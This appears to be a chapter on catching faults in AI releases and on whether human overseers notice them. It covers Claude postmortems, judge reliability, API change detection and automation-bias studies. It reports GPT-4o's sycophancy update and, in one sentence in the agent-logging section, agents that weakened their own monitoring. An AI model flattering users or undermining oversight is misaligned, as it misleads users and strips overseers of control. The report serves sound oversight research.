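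## Catching faults in a new release: Claude in 2025 and GPT-4o

A new release can be a retrained model or a change to a prompt, a setting or the software that runs the model, and any of these can make a system worse. At the model management stage, overseers look for such faults by comparing the new version with the old one, first on test cases and then on live requests. The comparison is harder for a chatbot than for a CT tool, because an open-ended answer has no single correct label. The chatbot makers Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of releases that went wrong.

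### From the registry to rollback

A model registry is a catalogue of a system's versions. According to Alenezi's *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), it records each version's origin, evaluation results and stage of deployment. Alenezi treats a version as a combination of code, data, feature definitions, model, prompts and computing environment. Behaviour depends on all of these, so overseers can't restore an earlier version from a registry that stores only the model.

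A cautious release has five steps:

1. **Offline comparison.** Both versions run on the same test cases.
2. **Shadow deployment.** The new version receives copies of live requests, and the software logs its answers, but users see only the old version's answers.
3. **Canary release.** A small share of live requests goes to the new version, and the team compares quality, speed and cost.
4. **A/B test.** The software randomly assigns users to one version or the other, and the team compares their ratings and behaviour.
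5. **Full release.** Everyone gets the new version, and the old one stays ready for rollback, which means putting it back into service.

Shadow deployment puts no users at risk, but it can't show how they would react to the new answers. Operators also have to stop a shadow copy of an AI agent from acting, or it might send a duplicate of every email. Rollback is often the fastest remedy because nobody has to understand the fault first, but it requires good records. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) uses a maturity scale from Microsoft that runs from 0 to 4. Organisations have central model tracking at level 2, but fully traceable releases with built-in A/B tests only at level 3.

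### How many outputs to compare

Suppose reviewers mark each output as faulty or acceptable. With p₁ and p₂ for the fault rates of the two versions, the number of outputs they must rate per version, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Old fault rate | New fault rate | Rated outputs per version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
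| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7,700 |

A canary release with a few hundred rated outputs can therefore catch a disaster but will usually miss a doubling of the fault rate from 1 to 2 per cent. Rating 2,300 outputs from each version, at two minutes per output, would take about 150 hours. A pass on a smaller sample is weak evidence that the new version is as good as the old one.

### Three faults in Claude

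Anthropic's language model, Claude, comes in different sizes, including Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. The following month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the model.

| Fault | Dates | Cause | Share of requests affected |
|---|---|---|---|
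| Wrong servers | From 5 August; fix deployed 4 September | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour on 31 August |
| Stray characters | 25 August to 2 September | A configuration error gave high probabilities to tokens that should be rare | Not published |
| Lost tokens | From 25 or 26 August; rolled back 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 | A code change exposed a compiler bug that could drop the most probable token | Not published |

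The stray characters were the easiest to recognise, since someone who asked a question in English might get a Thai word in the middle of the answer. The problem of lost tokens went back to at least December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut failed only under certain conditions, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

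Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, made spot checks and released changes to small groups first. The evaluations did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and an average over all requests dilutes a fault that affects few of them. If 10 per cent of answers are normally poor and the wrong server doubles that to 20 per cent, the overall rate rises only slightly when few requests reach that server.

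| Comparison | Poor answers | Rated outputs per group |
|---|---|---|
| Normal service and 0.8% of requests misrouted | 10% and 10.08% | 2.2 million |
| Normal service and 16% misrouted | 10% and 11.6% | 5,900 |
| Right servers and wrong servers | 10% and 20% | 200 |

These rates are invented, but they show why splitting results by server can matter more than collecting more of them.

At first Anthropic could not distinguish user reports of the faults from the usual variation in feedback. Each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms. A user whose request had gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, so some people had repeated trouble while others had none. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.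 On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped that day, but the engineers did not connect them with the change.

Scepticism about such complaints was reasonable, since they often turn out to be unfounded, as Willison observes in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*. In a late-August status notice that he quotes, Anthropic blamed 56.5 hours of poor answers from Opus 4.1 on a software rollout, which it said it had reversed. But Sonnet 4 requests kept going to the wrong servers for another week.

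Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, which could catch routing errors. It added a test for unexpected characters before each release and planned better tools for investigating user feedback without weakening privacy. These changes suit the causes of the faults well, but the postmortem gives no figures for how small a fault the new evaluations can detect.

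### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, was different. An update in April 2025 made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, including those of behaviour. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.
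- **User ratings** in a small A/B test suggested that people liked the new version.
- **Expert testers** were less happy. Some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

OpenAI had good numbers for the GPT-4o update but also a vague unease about it. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

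OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both, so a larger A/B test would not have helped. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main training signal that kept sycophancy in check, so the combined model needed its own sycophancy test. OpenAI could have responded to the testers' unease by running one, for example with a few hundred prompts in which the user states a false belief or a reckless plan.

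OpenAI began rolling out the new GPT‑4o release on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. The response was much faster than in the Claude case because the fault affected the whole release and its cause was obvious. The fault still reached a very large audience, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

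OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and promised to announce even small updates.

### Faults outside the model, and slow changes

Anthropic published another postmortem in April 2026, after about a month of investigating new complaints. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product around the model:

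| Change | Introduced | What went wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less thinking by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | Users found the tool less intelligent | 7 April |
| Clearing old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | 26 March | A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful | 10 April |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | Coding quality fell | 20 April |

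Rolling back the model would not have fixed these faults. Customers who reached the same models directly through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses, were unaffected. These cases support Alenezi's argument for versioning the whole configuration.

Anthropic's tests had again missed faults. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal tests, and only a broader set, run during the investigation, showed a 3 per cent drop. The memory bug got past code reviews and automated tests, and an unrelated experiment hid it from staff. Anthropic now wants more employees to use the exact version customers have. It also plans to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the system prompt, and to add a waiting period and gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence.

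A comparison with the previous version can also miss a change that builds up over several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes its models' habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures in metaphors. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not seem alarming, and the habit grew in later models. Analysts found the source by splitting live traffic by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, almost 80 times the rate in other responses. Training for that personality had rewarded creature metaphors, and the habit had spread. This habit was mostly harmless, but splitting traffic in the same way could reveal a more serious one. To catch gradual changes, a team should keep some answers from a much older version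 for comparison, as well as those from the last release.

### What replaces accuracy

Without labels, a team has to combine several imperfect measures of quality. One is a fixed set of test prompts, run regularly on the live service. Using the same prompts each time makes comparisons fair, but they cover only the faults somebody thought of. Some requirements can be checked automatically, such as whether code runs or an answer is in the right language. In October 2025, after complaints about OpenAI's programming agent, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that engineers had run evaluations on each type of hardware. They found slightly worse performance on some older machines and removed those machines.

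People reviewing a random sample of real answers can notice problems that nobody anticipated. They should not know which version wrote an answer, and they need permission to read users' conversations. Reviewing is slow, so teams also rely on user feedback, which takes little effort to collect but comes only from people who choose to give it. Feedback is much more useful with technical details attached. The Codex team linked each report to the hardware that had handled the request, and confirmed a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. The team found several small problems but no single large one that explained the complaints.

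The fourth measure is a language-model judge, a model that scores another model's answers against written criteria. It can score thousands of answers quickly, but it makes mistakes. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge with human raters on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

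The judge and the human raters agreed on 88.3 per cent of answers. The judge rejected 15 per cent of the answers that people accepted, often because they were right but not specific enough, so it put the error rate at 38 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the human raters. Some of the agreement was due to chance. Two raters who accepted and rejected the same numbers of answers as these two, but at random, would agree 55 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, is (0.883 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or 0.74. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 21 judge models and 541,000 judgments, found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than the chance-corrected figure for every model.

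If people have rated a sample, a team can correct the judge's fault rate:

true rate = (judge's rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The judge's false alarm rate is 15 per cent and it detects 97 per cent of wrong answers, so the correction brings 38 per cent back to 28. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate version of this idea and warns that a judge's accuracy can vary across a set of answers. The correction also can't remove the noise the judge adds. With this judge, telling a 2 per cent fault rate from 1 per cent would take about 32,000 outputs per version instead of 2,300. If a new version writes shorter answers, the judge may also reject more good ones and make the version look worse than it is.

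Judges that compare two answers can be swayed by the order of the answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), reversing the order changed 32 per cent of the small model Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 14.7 per cent of the stronger MiniMax-M2.7's. A team can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed verdict as a tie. Evidence on whether judges still prefer long answers is mixed. *Reliability without Validity* found almost no such bias in any of its 21 models, but in *When the Judge Changes*, padding an answer with harmless text still affected MiniMax about 13 per cent of the time.

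A judge that gives the same score every time may still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly related to human raters' scores. A vote among several judges may not help either. Earlier research cited in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that juries of models from different vendors can reduce bias, but that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. *When the Judge Changes* found that mixing model families does not by itself make the judges' errors independent.

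AI judges did better in *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026), where four from OpenAI and Google agreed closely on 250 answers, and one judge's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human ratings. However, the people were rating the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. A judge's reliability seems to depend on the task, so a team should test it on human-rated answers from its own system. The team should also keep the judge's version fixed, because a change of judge can be mistaken for a change in the system.

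### Logging what an agent does

An AI agent uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, for example by searching files, editing them and running tests. Naveed and colleagues point out that its final answer can hide loops, unnecessary or invalid tool calls, unfinished work and unsafe actions. If an agent paid a customer the right refund but opened 40 other customers' records first, someone who reviewed only the final answer would find nothing wrong.

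For every step, the log should therefore record which tool the agent used, what it sent, what came back, the time and the version of the system. An overseer can then use control charts to track measures such as tool calls per task, repeated calls and failed calls. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under, so an agent should not be able to change its own log.

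A Claude Code customer used such logs in early 2026. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 234,760 tool calls in 6,852 sessions. Claude wrote the analysis from the customer's data.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 33.7% |
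| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 5.9 |

The logs are good evidence that the agent's behaviour had changed, but not of the cause. The analysis links the decline to a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from users. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code according to Fortune (2026), replied in *Issue*, a discussion started by StanAngeloff, that the setting affects only the display. Anthropic's April postmortem confirmed other faults from 4 March onwards, but the number of files the agent read per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. The customer had also gone from running one to three sessions at once to running more than five, across ten projects, so the work itself may have changed. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every week would have helped distinguish changes in the agent from changes in its work.

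### When the provider changes the model without notice

A deployer that rents a model, like the bank with the hypothetical recruitment tool, has none of the provider's internal records. Its easiest precaution is to request a specific dated version, where the provider offers one, and log the model name returned with each answer. Vaughan (2026), in *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem*, notes that OpenAI's API returns the model name, but that its programming tool, when used with a ChatGPT subscription, does not show which model handled each turn. An unchanged name does not prove that the system is unchanged, since a provider can change the software or hardware behind it. Provider status pages are also worth following, though early notices may contain little detail. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially listed three affected services but did not describe the fault.

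Deployers can also test for changes themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because other requests share the same hardware. The method therefore averages several replies from each period, compares the averages for each token, and uses a permutation test to see whether chance could explain the difference.

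Hourly checks with the probability method would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The probability method was also the best of the three at detecting small alterations to five open models. The researchers monitored 189 API services for more than four months and found 37 suspected unannounced changes. But only 23 per cent of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return probabilities.

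For the others, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use only the text of the reply. They look for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost tied, then ask for answers at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls randomness. A token's probability is proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its score and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens are exactly tied and an update raises one score by 0.1. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50 to only 52.5 per cent, and detecting the change would take thousands of replies. At a temperature of 0.01, the token is chosen more than 99.99 per cent of the time, so a handful of replies is enough.

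The method finds such prompts by sending many random ones three times each and keeping those that produce different answers. For most of the live services tested, this search took fewer than 1,500 requests. Checks then cost about a thirtieth as much as with the next cheapest text-only method. The researchers tried it on 131 services from 34 providers.

As with input drift, an alarm from either method may have a harmless cause, such as the provider buying new chips. Both methods can also miss faults that affect few requests. When 0.8 per cent of Claude requests went to the wrong servers, a monitor sending one request an hour would have reached a wrong server about once every five days. Probes of the API would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, because the API was working normally.

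After an alarm, the deployer should run its own test prompts and compare the answers with saved ones, using human reviewers or a judge it has already tested. If quality has fallen, the deployer can roll back its own prompts and settings, but it can return to the earlier model only if the provider still offers it. A deployer whose service can't be interrupted therefore needs a second model, tested in advance on the same prompts.

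## Whether overseers notice faults and act on them

Scores, flags, charts and alarms protect people only if an overseer notices that something is wrong and acts on it. Most experiments on this test only whether people notice faults, usually by showing them one output at a time.

### Clinicians with a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to assess cases of acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a reasonably accurate model, and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately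 biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also got an explanation of each prediction, a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the model relied on.

| Model | Explanation | Change from baseline accuracy of 73.0% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard | Heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased | None | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
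| Biased | Heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps contained strong hints of bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model rated patients aged 80 or over as highly likely to have pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density instead of the lungs. Yet the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the clinicians' lost accuracy, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may still have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

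Three cases give a clinician very little chance to recognise a faulty model. A clinician who sees one 84-year-old with a high pneumonia score can't tell whether the model is biased or the patient has pneumonia. Someone responsible for systemic oversight, who could compare the scores of patients above and below 80, would detect the bias much more easily. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that clinicians follow bad advice than that the bias was undetectable.

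### Wrong ratings and experienced readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured it by asking 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

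| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated. The two columns also cover different mammograms, so some of the gap could come from one set being harder to read.

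Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 both times. Each group had so few readers that one unusually sceptical person could have made much of the difference.

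In a study of knee injuries, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals examined 200 MRI scans for a torn cruciate ligament both with and without AI, in two rounds at least 14 days apart and in random order. With AI, their average accuracy rose from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. But of the 290 errors they made with AI, 132 (45.5 per cent) were on scans that the AI got wrong and that they read correctly without it. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites this share as the kind of failure that the AI Act anticipates but cannot prevent.

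The clinicians did better than the 45.5 per cent figure suggests. The study's published breakdown implies that the AI was wrong in about 9 per cent of the 8,000 readings, and that the clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. When they had been right without the AI, they kept the right answer about three times in four. Some of the changes probably came from inconsistency on difficult scans rather than the AI's influence. When both the AI and the unaided clinician had been wrong about a scan, the clinician still got it right in the AI round almost four times in ten.

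Warnings didn't prevent the problem. Before the test, the researchers had told the clinicians how accurate the AI was, shown them examples of its mistakes and advised them not to rely on it when the confidence shown beside a diagnosis was low. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. Overseers who are asked by their organisation whether they rely too much on a system will probably also say no.

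People do not always trust AI more than a colleague, though. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the correct decision when a wrong first reading came from AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8 per cent) than with a person (85.0 per cent), because the AI was less specific at the chosen threshold.

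These experiments contain many more AI errors than an overseer would normally see. Half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment came from a biased model, and 30 per cent of the suggestions in the main mammogram set were wrong. In the German screening programme, by contrast, radiologists found a cancer in about one in 7,700 examinations that the tool had tagged as normal. People who go months without seeing an error have less reason to keep looking, so overseers may do worse at work than in an experiment.

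### Knowing about a bias and following it anyway

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested overseers who had been warned about a bias (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). First, 528 people in Italy and Germany did timed sums and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

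Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of these applicants. A third decided alone, a third received recommendations from a fair model, and a third received recommendations from a generic model. The researchers told those with the generic model that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

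The warning made no visible difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. They followed neither very closely, choosing an applicant only about 55 per cent of the time even when the AI graded that applicant two points higher than the other. The AI's weak influence still changed who benefited. Professionals favoured women when deciding alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants.

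Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the low rate of agreement as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. For oversight, which label applies matters less than the fact that people overrode the AI partly to suit their own preferences. The European Commission (2025) concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

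Incentives explain some of the result. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose did well, but nothing extra for choosing fairly. Following either AI would have earned most of them more than their own judgement did. In interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants, they put their company's interests above their own view of what was fair. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. A warning was not enough in this experiment, but an employer that rewarded fair decisions might see a different result.

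In medicine too, an overseer could recognise the right answer and still take the wrong action. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee doctors rated breast images and recommended what to do next, sometimes after seeing a wrong AI interpretation. The researchers scored the rating and the recommendation separately, so they could detect this kind of error. A hospital that audited only the ratings could miss a doctor who chose the right category but followed the AI's wrong advice on what to do next.

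### People overseeing AI agents

Overseers of AI agents have more to check, and an agent's work can look finished without being correct. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers compared what participants said about their checking with logs of what they did, where they looked and whether they found the defects. Participants who missed silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have revealed the problem, and some saw evidence of a defect and misread it.

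Showing people more of an agent's work doesn't necessarily help them find its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how to display an agent's steps. Participants given a long list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Faster checking is useful, but greater confidence without greater accuracy could make later mistakes harder to catch.

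Deployers nevertheless depend heavily on this kind of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on human evaluation. Systems with similar accuracy can require quite different amounts of review. In one example from the paper, two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points needed people to review 29.6 and 39.2 per cent of cases to reach the same 76 per cent reliability target. A likely reason is that one system's confidence was a better indicator of its errors.

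It is harder to say how well people oversee agents in their ordinary work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the field for relying on artificial checking tasks or purely conceptual arguments. A programmer who has to maintain the code may check it more carefully than a volunteer in a study would, but may check it less carefully when working to a deadline.

### When nearly every alarm is false

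Overseers who watch totals instead of single outputs depend on monitors to tell them when to look. Suppose an organisation runs 50 daily monitors, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. Together they give 50 × 0.01, or 0.5, false alarms a day, which is one every two days. Suppose also that a real fault occurs once in 100 days and the monitors catch it 80 per cent of the time. With m for the number of monitors, a for the daily false-alarm rate of each, f for the number of faults a day and d for the share of faults caught,

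share of alarms that are real = (f × d) / (f × d + m × a)

The share of alarms that are real is 0.008 / 0.508, or 1.6 per cent. In 100 days the overseer can expect 50 false alarms and 0.8 real ones. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the organisation spends about 32 hours on investigations for every fault it finds.

An overseer who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right more than 98 per cent of the time. Each false alarm makes the next one easier to dismiss, a problem known as alarm fatigue, and dismissing them does no harm until one signals a real fault. If the overseer investigates only half of the alarms, the organisation will act on 40 per cent of faults, even though the monitors detect 80 per cent.

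There is little direct evidence on how quickly this happens with alarms about AI systems. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found only four that reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates between 12 and 38 per cent. Those alerts were about patients, not faulty models. The rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the overridden alerts were correct, since an override may be the right decision and a low rate could mean that clinicians were following bad alerts. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, recommends that researchers measure alert fatigue alongside accuracy and work out which measurements should trigger action.

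### Fewer alarms, and some planted ones

The simplest remedy is to remove monitors that duplicate others or have never led anyone to act. A team can also make each monitor's threshold stricter, or wait until a monitor crosses its threshold two days in a row. The table compares these options. The detection rate for the stricter threshold is invented, and the last row assumes that the fault persists and that a monitor's results on different days are independent.

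| Arrangement | False alarms in 100 days | Real faults caught in 100 days | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 monitors, 1% false alarms | 50 | 0.8 | 1.6% |
| 10 monitors, 1% false alarms | 10 | 0.8 | 7.4% |
| 50 monitors, 0.1% false alarms, 60% of faults caught | 5 | 0.6 | 11% |
| 50 monitors, two days running | 0.5 | 0.64 | 56% |

Waiting for a second day looks best by a wide margin, but real monitors would gain less from it. A monitor that compares the last 30 days with reference data uses almost the same data from one day to the next, so a false alarm tends to repeat. A day's delay may also be too long for a system that makes urgent decisions. The second row assumes that the ten remaining monitors catch every fault the 50 did, which a team can check by replaying past faults.

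The team can also rank alarms by severity. Five monitors might cover faults that could cause serious harm within days. The team could have those five call someone immediately and put the other 45 in a weekly report. The five would cause about one unnecessary call every 20 days. The ranking should depend on how much harm a fault could do before the next report, not on the size of the drift score.

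A third remedy is to plant test faults. Airport security software similarly adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. For an AI system, the team could feed the monitors a copy of the day's data with the units of one blood test changed, or put a few cases with known wrong outputs into a review queue. The faults must not affect real decisions, and someone outside the group being tested must keep a list of them.

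Planting faults tests the whole process, including whether anybody read the message and knew what to do. It also gives overseers a reason to pay attention. If the organisation with 50 monitors planted ten faults in 100 days and the monitors detected eight, about 15 per cent of alarms would require a response instead of 1.6 per cent. But ten faults give only a rough estimate of the true detection rate. With eight detected, the 95 per cent interval runs from 49 to 94 per cent.

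### What organisations do after launch

Evidence from practice is thin. Naveed and colleagues found nine monitoring tools and methods with evaluations in live use, 24 with only offline or controlled tests, and 45 with no formal evaluation. The gap was widest for generative AI, where most of the evidence came from outside academic journals and from vendors.

In medicine, monitoring was more likely to lead to action where the hospital had already connected it to a procedure for correcting faults, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026). El Arab and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 18 empirical studies of clinical AI after its development. Some followed a system in live use, while others tested monitoring methods, examined readiness for deployment or ran a model silently alongside normal care. The live evidence came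 mostly from high-income countries and was weighted towards radiology. The search did not systematically cover regulators' or hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed some working programmes.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, concludes that human oversight vanishes when the software goes live. This conclusion is based on a review of 12 studies that the article doesn't name. Nearly all of the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system after launch. A hospital may have a mechanism that a paper about its model never mentions, so the finding is better read as a gap in what researchers report. That gap is itself a problem because it leaves other hospitals with no examples to copy.

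### A monitoring service for several hospitals

Many hospitals lack the staff to build their own monitors. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared service in which software processes the data inside each hospital and sends only summary results to a central dashboard. The researchers tested it at two large NHS trusts by running two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images. Several of them work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform.

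FAMOS monitors three things:

- **Input images.** A neural network turns each X-ray into a list of numbers, and a statistical test flags images that lie far from the rest.
- **The tools' outputs.** For every finding, CUSUM charts look for a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result, after allowing for the patient's age and sex.
- **Agreement between people and AI.** Readers accept or reject each tool's output, and the software tracks how often they accept it.

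The designers simulated 5,000 periods without drift and set each CUSUM limit so that about 5 per cent of them would cross it. This is much stricter than a 1 per cent chance of a false signal every day, but a tool that reports ten findings needs 20 charts, which would give one false signal on average over the period. The rule for images is looser. Its threshold is slightly above the level that the most unusual 10 per cent of images exceed, so it would flag nearly a tenth of images even if nothing were wrong with any of them.

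The third measure is the most novel, since few monitoring schemes track the overseers. Four readers at each trust reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Their agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Luis and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign of growing automation bias, but readers could also have learned what the tool does well. Planting some wrong outputs would distinguish the two explanations, because readers who had become too trusting would start to accept those too.

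The study shows that the software can run in two hospitals, but not that it would prevent harm, because nobody was using the AI to treat these patients. The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers extracted the second trust's data too late, so they could report on inputs and outputs at only one trust. With the same limit, a hospital that discovered a fault after two months would no longer have the raw data from when the fault began.

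ECRI, a US non-profit that works on medical device safety, has a contract with the Food and Drug Administration to help develop a framework for evaluating AI devices in real use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to take part. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the work in November but gave no timetable, budget or hospital names. ECRI has also expanded its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI, and the first AI reports have arrived. The network can collect reports of faults that staff notice, while the framework is meant to measure performance even when nobody has noticed a problem.

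Schabacker doubts the value of nominal human review. A hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray and still not know how often clinicians catch serious errors. He also wants hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device out of use. In practice, this means naming who can override the device in a single case, suspend it across a unit, and return it to service. A hospital can rehearse these decisions by planting a fault.

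### Whether a duty to oversee gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Such rules allow a government to use a risky algorithm as long as a person supervises it. If people can't reliably recognise the algorithm's mistakes, their supervision provides little protection but makes the algorithm look safe enough to use. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on the overseer rather than the people who chose the system. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is suitable for the decision and that the proposed oversight works.

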